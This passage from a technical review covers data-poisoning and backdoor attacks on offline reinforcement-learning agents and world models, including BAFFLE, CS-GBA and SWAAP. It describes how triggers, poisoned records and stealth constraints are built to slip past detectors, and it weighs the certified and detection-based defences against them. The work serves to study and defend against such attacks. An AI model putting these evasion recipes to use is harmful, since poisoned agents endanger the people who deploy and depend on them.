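An attacker who poisons a fixed data set can finish the attack before the victim starts training. In offline reinforcement learning, developers often train on records that other people collected, because practice with a real robot or car is slow and sometimes dangerous. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out that anyone who contributes to an open data set, or maintains one, can poison it without access to the environment or the training program.

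The data don't change while the attacker works, so the attacker has time to study all of them, train trial agents and run a slow search. A GAN trained on a fixed data set would not go out of date either, which avoids one of the main obstacles to using a generator against an online learner. But the attacker can't control which learning algorithm the victim uses, or correct the poison once the victim has downloaded it.

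### Learners that distrust unfamiliar actions

An offline agent can't try an action to learn its value. This is a problem for ordinary Q-learning because the update target uses the highest estimated value among the possible next actions. The network's estimates for actions missing from the data are unreliable, so taking the maximum tends to select overestimates, and no new experience corrects them.

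Most offline algorithms are therefore conservative. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers its value estimates for actions that the data do not support. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) chooses only among actions similar to those proposed by a generative model of the data. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids estimating the value of unseen actions.

This caution also weakens crude poisoning attacks. In its usual form, CQL's penalty lowers an action's value in proportion to how strongly the current estimates favour that action, and raises it in proportion to the action's share of the data. Suppose 99 records of a traffic situation show gentle steering, and one poisoned record pairs turning the wheel all the way with a high reward. If the network starts to favour the full turn with a weight of 60%, the penalty lowers that action's value with a strength of 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59.

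If the attacker adds a trigger and every record containing it shows a full turn, that action makes up 100% of the data for triggered states, and the penalty now raises its value. The learner is protected only to the extent that its network treats a triggered state like the ordinary states around it. The attacker therefore needs corruption that looks familiar but is distinct enough for the network to learn a different response. A GAN's discriminator is designed to assess this kind of familiarity, but none of the attacks described below uses one.

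### BAFFLE: a second agent that tries to fail

BAFFLE plants a backdoor, so the attacker needs a harmful action for each state. Gong and colleagues find these actions by training a second agent on the same data to minimise the return. On HalfCheetah, the best normal agent scored 4,706 and the second agent scored −374. Searching the data for low rewards finds few harmful actions, because the data usually come from reasonable policies. Lowering the reward of good actions in triggered states is not enough, since it discourages one action without promoting a particular bad one.

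This trick suits offline learning because the data set already contains many positions. An online agent with the same goal would make the robot fall over immediately and never learn how to fail from other positions.

The attacker then picks 10% of the records at random, adds the trigger to each state, replaces the action with the failing agent's choice, and raises the reward to the 75th percentile of the rewards in the data. A higher reward would be easier to notice. For the robots, the trigger sets three velocity readings to their median values. For a driving task, it is a 4-by-4-pixel white patch in a 48-by-48-pixel image.

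The victims were agents trained with nine offline algorithms, including CQL, BCQ, IQL and behavioural cloning, which copies the actions in the data. Without the trigger, poisoning reduced performance by 3.4% on average. The table shows the average loss when the trigger appeared, where 100% would mean the victim performed as badly as the failing agent.

| Task | Trigger every 50 steps | Trigger every 10 steps | Trigger for 20 steps in a row |
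|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 28.3% | 45.8% | 63.2% |
| HalfCheetah | 12.9% | 36.2% | 53.9% |
| Walker2D | 14.9% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| Lane keeping | 5.2% | 20.1% | 47.4% |

A robot episode lasts 1,000 steps, so for the three robots the trigger appears equally often in the first and last columns. Showing the trigger in an unbroken run does much more harm, presumably because an agent can recover from an isolated mistake. The last HalfCheetah figure is slightly too high. The returns listed for one algorithm, BEAR, imply a loss of 52%, not the printed 78.9%, and using the corrected loss would lower the average to about 51%.

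Conservatism helped CQL agents only a little. With 20 triggered steps in a row, they lost 49.5% of their performance on average across the tasks, compared with 59.9% for behavioural cloning and 65.3% for the most vulnerable algorithm. An offline version of SAC lost only 44%, but it had learned little in most of the tasks, so its performance had less room to fall.

Developers often adapt a downloaded agent to their own data, so Gong and colleagues also fine-tuned the poisoned agents on the clean records that the poison had replaced. Performance with the trigger changed by −0.9% to +8.1%, depending on the task. The backdoor survived, but the fine-tuning lasted only a tenth as long as the original training.

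Their detection results are less discouraging than the averages suggest. Activation clustering divides the victim's internal responses into two groups and flags the smaller one if it is small enough. On Hopper, 10.4% of the records it flagged were poisoned, about the same as random selection would give at a poisoning rate of 10%. But when the victim was a CQL agent in the lane-keeping task, the method found all the poisoned records with no false alarms, and it did almost as well with IQL. A defender who has the data set can train several agents on it purely for inspection, but it is hard to know which agent's results to trust, because the same method found no poison with CQL on HalfCheetah.

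BAFFLE uses no generative model. The failing agent supplies the harmful actions, and the false rewards tie them to a fixed trigger.

### Removing rare behaviour from the data

A data set can also become dangerous through what it lacks. Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from a standard measure of how well the data cover the behaviour of a good policy $\pi$:

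$$C = \sup_{(s,a)} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

Here $d^\pi$ is how often the good policy would visit a state and take an action, $\mu$ is how often that state-action pair occurs in the data, and $C$ is the largest ratio between them. If a good driver spends 2% of the time in sharp turns and 0.5% of the data show sharp turns, the ratio is 4. For a sequence of decisions, the ratios multiply, so a ratio of 2 at each of five steps becomes 32. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the upper bound on the error in the agent's value estimates can grow as $C^l$ for sequences of $l$ steps.

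The derivation has a gap, because it assumes that $C$ also limits how much the two policies can differ within a single state. Suppose a good policy reaches some state 1% of the time and always brakes there, while 10% of the data come from that state and a tenth of those records show braking. Braking in that state then makes up 1% of the good policy's behavior and 1% of the data. The ratio is 1, although the good policy is 10 times as likely to brake once it is in that state. A large upper bound also doesn't prove that the actual error is large. The case for the attack therefore depends on the experiments.

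The attack has four steps:

1. Group similar state-action pairs into a few clusters (eight for Walker2D).
2. Write each sequence of five steps as a list of clusters and merge repeats, so that 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 becomes 3, 5.
3. Count these patterns and select the rarest ones, up to the poisoning budget.
4. Try several small changes to the states and actions of each selected sequence, and keep the version whose pattern is most common in the data.

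A rare sharp turn might then look like one more stretch of nearly straight driving. The attack does not change the rewards, so checking their range would not reveal it. It needs no trigger, so the victim always performs badly, and ordinary testing would expose the problem but not its cause.

With 1% of the data poisoned, CQL, BEAR, BCQ and behavioural cloning agents lost an average of 83% of their return across three robots and the driving task. CQL's return on Walker2D fell from 3,132 to 438. The average loss rose to 90% when the attacker first trained an agent and clustered its internal features instead of the raw data. Zhou and colleagues also report that the attack did more damage than deleting the rare sequences, probably because it also changes the frequency of common patterns.

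The changes can be larger than the stated limit of 5% suggests, because the limit is 5% of the largest entry in the state or action. In a state with entries of 10 and 0.1, the attacker can change either one by almost 0.5, so the smaller could rise to nearly six times its original value.

An attacker who could see only 1% of the data and used a poisoning rate of 1% still reduced CQL's return by 70%, which is hard to accept without replication. The poisoning rate must refer to the part of the data the attacker can see, because the same test includes a rate of 5%. In a Walker2D data set of a million transitions, the size that Gong and colleagues list for theirs, about 100 slightly altered transitions would therefore have been enough to cause this drop.

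Zhou and colleagues tested stealth with GradCon, an anomaly detector, which scored about 12% on both clean and poisoned data. They did not test whether the altered states and actions still fit the environment's dynamics, but they suggest checking this as a defence. They also suggest that a defender could use generative models to add synthetic trajectories where the data are sparse. The attack has no generator and relies on clustering and repeated trials.

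### CS-GBA: fewer records, chosen more carefully

*CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor attack designed specifically for conservative learners. It poisons 5% of the data, half as much as BAFFLE.

The attacker trains a Q-network on the clean data and poisons the records whose value estimates are furthest from their update targets. These records produce the largest updates, so corrupting them should have a wider effect. The attacker also uses this network to choose the harmful action, starting from the recorded action and taking a few small steps in the direction that lowers its estimated value. The new action is worse but still close to one in the data, so a conservative learner has less reason to treat it as unreliable.

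The third choice is the trigger. The attacker finds a reading that is strongly correlated with others and sets it to its 95th percentile, leaving the others unchanged. In a car, this might be a speedometer reading of 110 km/h while the wheels are barely turning. Each reading is normal by itself, so a filter that checks them separately doesn't detect the trigger.

The trigger is in-distribution only in the sense that each reading stays within its normal range. The combination of readings is still abnormal, as Zhao, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge.

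The next table compares the two attacks when the trigger appears every ten steps. Each cell gives the return without the trigger, followed by the return with it.

| Task and victim | BAFFLE, 10% poisoned | CS-GBA, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2D, CQL | 3,402 / 1,336 | 3,430 / 452 |
| Walker2D, IQL | 1,227 / 511 | 1,429 / 141 |
| Walker2D, BCQ | 2,052 / 1,081 | 2,035 / 372 |
| HalfCheetah, CQL | 4,695 / 2,944 | 4,726 / 2,873 |
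| HalfCheetah, IQL | 4,641 / 3,367 | 4,672 / 2,395 |
| Hopper, CQL | 951 / 29 | 1,941 / 33 |
| Hopper, BCQ | 2,157 / 2,043 | 2,174 / 1,139 |

CS-GBA's advantage over BAFFLE is clear on Walker2D but depends heavily on how often the trigger appears. When it appeared every 20 steps, the CQL agent still earned 3,166 under CS-GBA, a loss of only 8%, and 3,234 under BAFFLE. The benefit of selecting which records to poison also depends on the trigger's timing. When the trigger appeared every ten steps, the agent earned 2,972 with random records poisoned and 452 with selected ones. When the trigger lasted 20 steps in a row, the two methods gave 1,803 and 1,791.

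On Hopper, BAFFLE halved the CQL agent's return even without the trigger. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues attribute this to BAFFLE's median trigger, whose values also occur in ordinary states. Their explanation seems right for their data, because switching CS-GBA to a median trigger had the same effect. But in BAFFLE's own experiments, the CQL agent on Hopper scored 3,075 without the trigger after training on a data set that included expert play, so the weakness may depend on the data. Doubling CS-GBA's budget to 10% also reduced the Hopper agent's return without the trigger, to 937.

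Because the poison succeeds against conservative learners, Zhao, Qiu and colleagues infer that it is hard to detect, but they did not run a separate detector on the data. The size of the false reward is also unclear, because they describe it as the maximum in the text but use the 75th percentile in their algorithm, which would be much less conspicuous. The attacker relies on the gradients of the Q-network and uses no generative model. The only generative model in these experiments is part of BCQ, one of the victims. If that model trains on the poisoned data, it learns to propose the attacker's actions too.

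### Bending a world model

An agent with a world model chooses its actions by predicting their consequences, so an attacker can mislead it by corrupting those predictions. Suppose a robot can step onto firm ground or off a ledge, and its model predicts a return of 5 for the ground and 2 for the ledge. If poisoned data shift the predicted landing point slightly and raise the ledge's predicted return to 5.5, the robot steps off, even though its planner and rewards are correct.

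*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, published in June 2026, presents an attack of this kind called SWAAP. The main victim is TD-MPC2, an agent that uses its model at each step to compare 512 three-step action sequences, then carries out only the first action of the best one. Its developer has trained the model on a million clean transitions and fine-tunes it on 5,000 new ones. The attacker can replace the recorded next state in 500 (10%) of the new transitions, but leaves the starting states, actions and rewards unchanged. In the main experiments, the attacker knows the victim's parameters.

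SWAAP first searches for a harmful target model, with parameters $\psi$, that stays close to the true dynamics $P$:

$$\min_{\psi}\ J(P, \theta^*(\psi)) + \lambda L(P_\psi, P) \quad \text{such that} \quad \theta^*(\psi) \in \arg\max_{\theta} J(P_\psi, \theta).$$

The policy $\theta^*(\psi)$ does best inside the false model, and $J(P, \theta^*(\psi))$ is its return in the real environment. $L$ measures the model's prediction error, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that error. The attacker therefore wants a model that is nearly correct but whose best policy does badly in the real environment.

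To find one, the attacker needs to know how the imagined return responds to a change in the model. The researchers derive this gradient for a model that predicts probabilities:

$$\nabla_\psi J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R_t + \gamma V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\big)\, \nabla_\psi \log P_\psi(s_{t+1}\,|\,s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The formula resembles a policy gradient, but it changes the probabilities of next states instead of the probabilities of actions. To make a plan look better, the attacker makes valuable next states more likely in the model after the plan's actions. The search alternates between finding the best policy inside the current model and changing the model so that the harmful policy outperforms that policy.

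The attacker can't install this target model directly, so the second stage creates data that push the victim's model towards it. SWAAP selects the transitions that the target model predicts worst and adjusts their next states to minimise

$$(1-\alpha)\big(1-\cos(G_{\text{real}}, G_{\text{target}})\big) + \alpha \sum_i \big(\lVert \tilde s'_i - s'_i\rVert - \lVert P_{\psi_0}(s_i,a_i) - s'_i\rVert\big)^2.$$

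The first term is gradient alignment again, applied to a model of the environment instead of a policy. It makes training on the poisoned data ($G_{\text{real}}$) change the model in the same direction as training on the target model's predictions ($G_{\text{target}}$). The second term enforces stealth by making the distance between the false next state $\tilde s'$ and the true one $s'$ match the clean model's normal error. If the true position is 3.0 and the clean model predicts 3.1, the attacker should change the recorded position by about 0.1.

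The weight $\alpha$ balances damage against plausibility, as it does in pGAN, but SWAAP uses a distance instead of a discriminator and has no GAN. The distance limits how far the record moves but doesn't ensure that it moves in a believable direction. In the example, a value of 3.1 would match the model's prediction, while 2.9 would double the apparent error.

### Which planners the attack harmed

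The table gives average returns over ten runs for seven of the twelve main tasks. "Random target" uses the same second stage with randomly disturbed transitions as the target. "Overwrite" installs the harmful target model directly.

| Task | Clean | Random target | SWAAP | Overwrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, walking | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| Dog, running | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Cheetah, running | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |
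| Hand twirling a pen | 3,574 | 3,024 | 2,771 | 2,743 |
| Robot arm, pushing | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |
| Robot arm, soccer | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 | 1,555 |
| Robot arm, stacking | 170 | 137 | 141 | 106 |

Across all twelve tasks, SWAAP lowered the return by between 4% and 25%, with an average of about 13%. The abstract calls this substantial, which is generous. In pushing and stacking, the random target did more damage, so the elaborate first stage did not help there. However, the settings for these runs favoured stealth, and the attack was much stronger with looser ones. When the researchers reduced $\alpha$ from 0.99 to 0.9 for the walking humanoid, its return fell to 521. Poisoning 30% of the data reduced it further, to 242.

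The planning horizon mattered even more. In a separate test with 512 candidate sequences, the attack cut the humanoid's return from 855 to 594 when it planned three steps ahead, and from 687 to 49 when it planned six steps ahead. Small prediction errors have more time to build up in a longer plan. The researchers describe the attack as slightly weaker at long horizons, but their results support this only where the planner barely worked even without the attack.

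The attack also harmed DINO-WM, a planner that uses images to choose the action sequence expected to end closest to a goal. Poisoning 15% of the fine-tuning data reduced DINO-WM's success rate at pushing a T-shaped block from 92% to 77%. A preliminary test dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the victim's parameters. Poison designed on a model for robot soccer reduced a different, multi-task model's return from 1,380 to 1,115 on soccer and from 1,290 to 1,064 on pushing. Returns varied so much between episodes that this is only weak evidence.

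One variant keeps consecutive records consistent: when it changes a next state, it makes the same change to the starting state of the following record. With 5% of the transitions poisoned, the walking humanoid's score still dropped to 784. An attacker can therefore keep a trajectory consistent without a generator, at least when each change is small.

### How well the poison hides

The researchers measure stealth mainly by the average difference between the recorded next states and the clean model's predictions. This average barely changed in most tasks, but it covers the whole data set, 90% of which is untouched. In the running cheetah task, it rose from 0.028 to 0.034. If the poisoned records account for the whole increase, their own average must be about 0.088, roughly three times the normal level.

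For a better test, the researchers used a sequential detector called the cumulative-sum method (CUSUM), which adds up unusually large prediction errors along a trajectory and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. In the pushing task, it detected 40% of the poisoned trajectories at $\alpha = 0.1$, with false alarms on 6% of the clean ones. At $\alpha = 0.9$, it detected only 8%, which is hardly better than guessing. The results for the walking humanoid were similar, but they come from only ten poisoned trajectories. The researchers did not report this test for the cheetah, where, judging by the average, the poison would probably be easier to find.

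TRIM, a robust training method, lowered the humanoid's return from 521 to 183. In each round of training, it drops the transitions that fit the clean model least well, here 20% of them. Even if all the dropped transitions were clean, the share of poison would rise only from 10% to 12.5%. That increase alone would not explain the result, because poisoning 20% of the data without TRIM left a return of 317. TRIM probably also removed the unusual clean transitions that would have corrected the model, much as the researchers suspect.

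### De-Pois: a GAN on the defender's side

De-Pois, a defence from 2021, uses GANs to protect a learner. The defender starts with a small set of trusted data, uses a GAN to generate more data like them, and trains a mimic model to imitate a model trained only on clean data. Samples that produce unusual outputs from the mimic model are probably poisoned. The defender doesn't need to know which attack produced them.

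*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* cites De-Pois as the basis for its deviation detector, but the detector uses the victim's pretrained world model as the reference and has no GAN. This makes the detector easier to evade, because the attacker knows that model and designed the poison around its errors. The results therefore don't show how well De-Pois itself would work, since a mimic model that the attacker had never seen might detect changes that the pretrained model misses.

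De-Pois also seems well suited to detecting CS-GBA's trigger, because a discriminator trained on whole transitions can learn which readings normally occur together. It would be less useful if the trusted data covered only common situations, since it might then reject the rare but genuine behaviour that Zhou and colleagues found important.

### What a certificate guarantees

Detectors and robust training can fail against an attack their designers did not foresee. A certified defence comes with a proof that poisoning below a certain amount cannot change the result. *COPA*, from 2022, has policies vote in the same way as the federated defence of Fang and colleagues, but trains each policy on a separate group of trajectories from the offline data set.

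Suppose 100 policies vote, 70 to brake and 30 to accelerate. Each trajectory belongs to only one group, so a poisoned trajectory can change at most one vote. With 19 poisoned trajectories, braking still wins by at least 51 to 49, whatever they contain. With 20, the attacker could force a tie, so the certificate no longer guarantees anything for this state. Even a unanimous vote can't guarantee anything once the attacker poisons half of the groups.

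The certificate guarantees that the poison won't change the action, but not that the action is good. It also applies to one state at a time, and a single changed action can lead to states where the votes are closer. *COPA* therefore also calculates a lower bound on the return across the different actions that the poison could cause.

Random poisoning quickly exceeds what this kind of guarantee can tolerate. BAFFLE alters 10% of the transitions, so the chance that a trajectory of 1,000 steps contains none of them is almost zero. The attack therefore reaches every group, and the certificate guarantees nothing, however many groups there are. The defender could divide the data by transition instead of by trajectory, but 100,000 poisoned transitions out of a million would require more than 200,000 groups, each with fewer than five transitions to learn from.

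*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2025, provides guarantees for single actions and for the overall return through differential privacy. The learner adds noise during training so that no single record can have much influence on the result. In the simplest version, changing one record can multiply or divide the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\epsilon}$, and changing $r$ records by at most $e^{r\epsilon}$. If the best action has a probability of 0.8 and the next one 0.1, the best action is certain to stay ahead as long as

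$$0.8\,e^{-r\epsilon} > 0.1\,e^{r\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, this holds for up to 103 altered records, or about 2% of a fine-tuning set of 5,000 transitions, while SWAAP alters 10%. A smaller $\epsilon$ would extend the guarantee to more altered records, but it requires more noise, so the agent would learn less from the clean data too.

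## How the attacks are tested and compared

Researchers measure the strength of poisoning attacks in different ways. One attack lowers a network's throughput by 36.5%, another makes an agent take a target action every time it sees the trigger, and a third needs to poison only 0.025% of the training steps. Interpreting these results requires knowing what each one measures and what the experimenters compared it with.

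### Measures of damage

The most common measure is the loss of return against a clean run, which is a run of the same learner without the attack. As a percentage, it is

$$100 \times \frac{J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{attacked}}}{J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{floor}}},$$

where $J$ is the average return and $J_{\text{floor}}$ is the score that counts as total failure. Many papers set the floor at zero, which makes sense only if scores can't be negative. advRL-GAN cut a Pong agent's score from 20.62 to −12.07. That is a loss of 159% with the floor at zero, and 79% with the floor at −21, the lowest possible score. Gong and colleagues avoided this problem in BAFFLE by using the return of an agent trained to fail as the floor.

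The measured loss also depends on how the experimenters test the policy. Unless they test it on clean observations, the loss includes test-time errors. Xu and colleagues report the best score from any epoch of training. This is a strict standard for the attacker, because one good policy early in training makes the attack look weaker even if the final policy is useless. An operator who deploys the final policy could therefore see a larger loss than Xu and colleagues report.

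When an attacker wants the victim to follow a particular target policy, the natural measure is agreement, which is the share of steps at which the victim takes the action that policy would take. Agreement must also be compared with a clean run. For example, if the target policy is to brake at every junction and the attacked car brakes at 80% of them, but a clean car already brakes at 70%, the attack accounts for only 10 percentage points. Agreement also gives every step equal weight, although one wrong action at a critical moment can matter more than a hundred elsewhere. The action consistency ratio, which compares the victim's actions with its own actions on clean screens, has the same weakness.

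The backdoor success rate is the share of triggered states in which the agent takes the target action. Experimenters have to report it with the clean return (the return without the trigger), because an agent that always takes the target action has a perfect success rate but is obviously broken. A high success rate doesn't guarantee much harm. If the target action is to do nothing, as in some of the Breakout tests, the agent may lose very little by taking it once.

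### Measures of cost and stealth

The poisoning rate is the share of training steps or stored transitions that the attacker alters. Kiourti and colleagues used a rate of 0.025% for TrojDRL, which would be 2,500 steps in a run of 10 million. Cui and colleagues used 0.003%, or 300 steps in a run of that length, when they compared BadRL with TrojDRL on Pong and Breakout.

A percentage can mislead if the reader doesn't know the total. SWAAP's 10% is only 500 transitions, or 0.05% if the total includes the million clean transitions from the model's earlier training. In federated learning, the rate is usually the share of participants who are malicious, and each of them may replace everything it uploads. The rate also doesn't show how often the victim reuses each false record, which depends on whether it has a replay buffer.

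The size of each change matters as much as the number of changes. For images, researchers usually limit the largest change to any pixel or the total distance between the two images. For rewards, Xu and colleagues set the limit on a single change above

$$\frac{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}{L_{\max}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest returns a policy can expect and $L_{\max}$ is the length of the longest episode. Below that level, they argue, no attack may have any influence on learning. They keep the total for an episode below $V_{\max} - V_{\min}$. On Hopper, where the limits are 25 and 2,500, the attacker can make 100 full-sized changes per episode. If another change would exceed a limit, the attacker has to leave the reward alone. These rules make the comparison between attacks fair, but they don't show whether a defender would notice a change of 25.

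Detection rates need to be reported with a false-alarm rate, the share of clean data flagged by mistake, because a detector that flags everything catches every attack. Against a version of SWAAP with little stealth, the CUSUM detector had a detection rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 6%. At these rates, in a batch of 1,000 trajectories with 100 poisoned ones, it would flag 40 poisoned trajectories and 54 clean ones. If only 10 were poisoned, it would flag 4 poisoned trajectories and 59 clean ones, so the defender would spend most of their time checking clean data.

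*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* also reports the area under the curve (AUC), which covers all thresholds. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned trajectory gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the robot-pushing task, the AUC was 0.864 for the version with little stealth and 0.509 for the main version. Like the detection rate, the AUC applies only to the detector tested.

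Attacker computation is the least standardised of these measures. Some researchers give running times, while others count trial updates. Xu and colleagues say the attacker of Sun, Huo and Huang needs more computation than the learning agent itself. Zhang and colleagues give a formula in which their GAN's computation grows with the sizes of its layers, but they give no running times. Published times can also leave out preparation, such as training a second agent to fail or practising in a simulator. Measures of computation also leave out the difficulty of gaining access, and write access to a replay buffer is usually harder to get than a rented graphics card.

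### How much of the damage comes from the design

Almost any corruption can do some harm by making the data worse. To measure what an attack's design adds, experimenters need to compare the attack with random corruption of equal budget. Suppose the agent's return is 500 without corruption, 450 with random corruption and 300 under the attack. The attack lowers the return by 200 points, but random corruption alone lowers it by 50, so the design accounts for the other 150.

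Attacks compared on an equal budget should be limited to the same number and size of changes. Xu and colleagues gave the random attack an advantage by testing it with rewards raised and with rewards lowered, then reporting whichever version did more damage.

SWAAP's random target is a similar control. For the walking humanoid, the design accounts for 51 of the 93 points lost. For a robot arm lifting a cube, the return was 193 without an attack, 178 with the random target and 175 with SWAAP, so the design accounts for only 3 of the 18 points lost.

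The same researchers also tested parts of the design separately. The attack on the walking humanoid was weaker when they chose transitions at random instead of choosing those that fit the target model worst. Writing the target model's predictions directly into the data, without aligning the gradients, was also less effective than the full method. Tests like these are more informative than a comparison with an unrelated attack because they change only one thing at a time.

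### The main attacks side by side

The table gives one representative result for each of the main attacks. The last row is a test-time attack, included because it uses a GAN against a reinforcement learning agent.

| Attack | What it corrupts | Attacker's access | Generator, and what its loss rewards | Victim and environment | Budget | Result | Defences tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated GAN attack | One layer of the uploaded models | Structure and parameters of the global model | Yes: fooling the discriminator | DQN, base stations | 3 of 20 participants | Throughput down 36.5% | Krum, autoencoder, knowledge distillation |
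| pGAN | Training images | Victim's model and training data | Yes: fooling the discriminator and raising the classifier's loss on the poison | Classifier, handwritten 3s and 5s | 40% of images | Error up from 2.5% to over 12% | Outlier filter |
| VagueGAN | Images of malicious clients | Those clients' own data | Yes: fooling a weakened discriminator | Federated classifier, CIFAR-100 | 30% of clients | Accuracy down from 55.7% to 39.4% | Outlier tests on uploads, model consistency |
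| Action evasion | Rewards | States, actions and rewards as they arrive | No | SAC, Hopper | 2% of steps | Best return down from 3,496 to 55 | None |
| TrojDRL | States, rewards and, in the strong version, actions | Training process | No | Policy-gradient agent, five Atari games | 0.025% of steps | Target action in 99% to 100% of triggered states | Neural Cleanse |
| Q-Incept | Stored states, actions and rewards | Victim's training records | No | PPO, Q*bert | 0.3% of steps | Target action in 100% of triggered states | State sanitisation |
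| BAFFLE | States, actions and rewards | Data set | No | Nine offline learners, HalfCheetah | 10% of records | Return down 36.2% with a trigger every ten steps | Activation clustering, fine-tuning |
| SWAAP | Recorded next states | Victim's parameters and fine-tuning data | No | TD-MPC2, walking humanoid | 10% of 5,000 transitions | Return down from 868 to 775 | Deviation filter, CUSUM, TRIM |
| advRL-GAN (test-time) | Screens | Victim's rewards and its lowest-ranked actions | Yes: fooling the discriminator, inducing the worst action and keeping changes small | A3C, Pong | No fixed budget; the loss penalises large changes | Score down from 20.62 to −12.07 | Adversarial training, in a later study |

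All these results come from simulations, games or standard image collections. The researchers who designed each attack also chose the defences to test it against, except for the adversarial training in the last row. Q-Incept is the only attack in the table whose designers tested an attacker who had prepared for the defence.

The attacks can't be ranked by the size of their results. The federated GAN attack lowered throughput by 36.5% and SWAAP lowered the humanoid's return by 11%, but the first attacker replaces parameters on 15% of the participants, while the second makes small changes to 500 recorded states. A backdoor success rate of 100% doesn't show a stronger attack than either, because it doesn't measure loss of return. SWAAP's own results also vary widely by task, with losses of between 4% and 25%.

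A fair ranking requires the same victim, task and limits for every attack. Rathbun and colleagues did this for three backdoor attacks, and Xu and colleagues did it for action evasion and VA2C-P on one task. In both cases, the researchers' own attack won, and they knew best how to tune it.

### Problems particular to GANs

Fooling the generator's own discriminator isn't an independent test, because the attacker trains the discriminator and chooses its size and when to stop, and a weak discriminator is easy to fool. Muñoz-González and colleagues also note that a harmful generator should never fool the discriminator completely. Poison has to differ from the genuine data to do damage, so the discriminator should always do better than guessing. The attacker therefore can't use its accuracy to decide when training is finished, although that might work with an ordinary GAN. In their experiments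 on digits, they updated the discriminator and the classifier four times for every update of the generator.

Stealth has to be tested with a detector outside the GAN, such as the outlier filter used here. The filter missed most of the poisoned data at false-alarm rates of about 5% and about 10%, so the result doesn't depend on one favorable threshold, but it covers only one kind of filter.

Muñoz-González and colleagues also warn that pGAN is prone to mode collapse, and they used standard remedies such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Collapse can make an attack look stealthier than it is. If genuine rewards range from 0 to 10 and a collapsed generator always produces a reward of 5, each false record will pass a range check. But a defender who examines 100 of them together will see that the rewards are identical.

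Mode collapse distorts the poisoning rate as well, since 1,000 copies of one transition don't affect the victim's training in the same way as 1,000 different ones. Experimenters could check for it by comparing the average distance between generated samples with that between genuine ones. Zhang and colleagues don't report this comparison for their false layers. Their GAN could easily have memorised some of its few examples, in which case the attack would amount to uploading old layers.

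Experimenters could measure how far generated transitions break the rules of the environment by training a separate model of the environment on clean data and comparing its prediction errors on generated and genuine transitions. If the generated transitions follow the rules, the errors should match in both average and spread, in rare states as well as common ones. The federated GAN generates parameters instead of transitions, so there seems to be no published measurement of how well a poisoning GAN can imitate the environment's dynamics.

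### Controls for a GAN attack

The simplest control replaces the GAN with noise that has the same basic statistics. For the federated attack, experimenters would calculate the mean and covariance of the saved layers (how much each weight varies, and how the weights vary together), then draw random layers from a normal distribution with those values. If these layers did as much damage and were as hard to detect, the GAN would be unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues did not try this. Sun, Gao and colleagues compared VagueGAN with heavy random noise, but did not match the noise's statistics to those of the generated images. The control is worth running because Salem and colleagues found that random triggers worked as well as generated ones.

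Another control is a generator trained without the damage term. pGAN can be trained this way by putting all the weight on plausibility, but Muñoz-González and colleagues tested this setting only on the two clouds of points. On digits, the highest weight they put on plausibility was 0.9, so the damage term still had some effect. Yu and Sun ran a test without the term for the worst action, but their attacker still received a reward for lowering the victim's score.

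The federated GAN has no damage term to remove, so the useful test is to add one, for example by rewarding the generator for false layers that raise the DQN's error on recorded transitions. Zhang and colleagues expect the harm to come from changing the kind of noise fed to the generator after training. A simpler test would keep the same kind of noise as in training. If this did just as much damage, the change of noise could not be the cause.

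Most of the GAN studies included a detector that the generator had not trained against: the outlier filter for pGAN, the tests on uploaded models for VagueGAN, and Krum and the autoencoder for the federated GAN. But Zhang and colleagues report only how well the network performed with each defence, not what share of malicious stations the autoencoder excluded or how many honest stations it excluded by mistake. Throughput alone doesn't show whether a defence left performance low because it missed the attackers or because it threw away too many honest models.

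The hardest test for the attacker is a defender who knows the method. In the federated case, the server could train the same kind of GAN on the global models it has sent out, generate false layers, and train a classifier to recognise them. The model-consistency defence against VagueGAN comes closest because it looks for a known trait of the attack, but it doesn't train on generated examples. A complete test would then let the attacker respond, as Rathbun and colleagues did with Q-Incept.

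Zhang and colleagues argue that defences which withstand their two intelligent attacks must also work against other common poisoning attacks. This assumes that attacks can be ranked by strength and that a defence which stops a strong attack will also stop the rest. Their own results contradict this, because the Krum defence worked better against the more damaging of the two attacks.

### How many runs a result needs

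Two training runs of the same agent can end with very different scores because chance affects the initial weights, the exploration and often the environment. An attack with no effect can therefore seem to work if the attacked runs score poorly by chance. Researchers control this randomness with a random seed, the number that starts the program's random number generator, and each new seed gives an independent run.

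*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) shows that random seeds alone can produce a statistically significant difference in results. The researchers trained the same agent ten times with TRPO, an older policy-gradient method, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and found a difference with a p-value of 0.0016. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance is involved.) In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer compared two sets of five runs of another algorithm, DDPG, using identical code. They got a p-value of 0.031, which would normally count as evidence that one algorithm was better.

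Too few runs can also hide a real difference. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG whose average scores differed by 1,382 points in a first test. If that was the true difference, five runs of each version would have a 51% chance of missing it. With ten runs, the chance falls to 19%.

A standard formula gives the approximate number of runs needed for each version:

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

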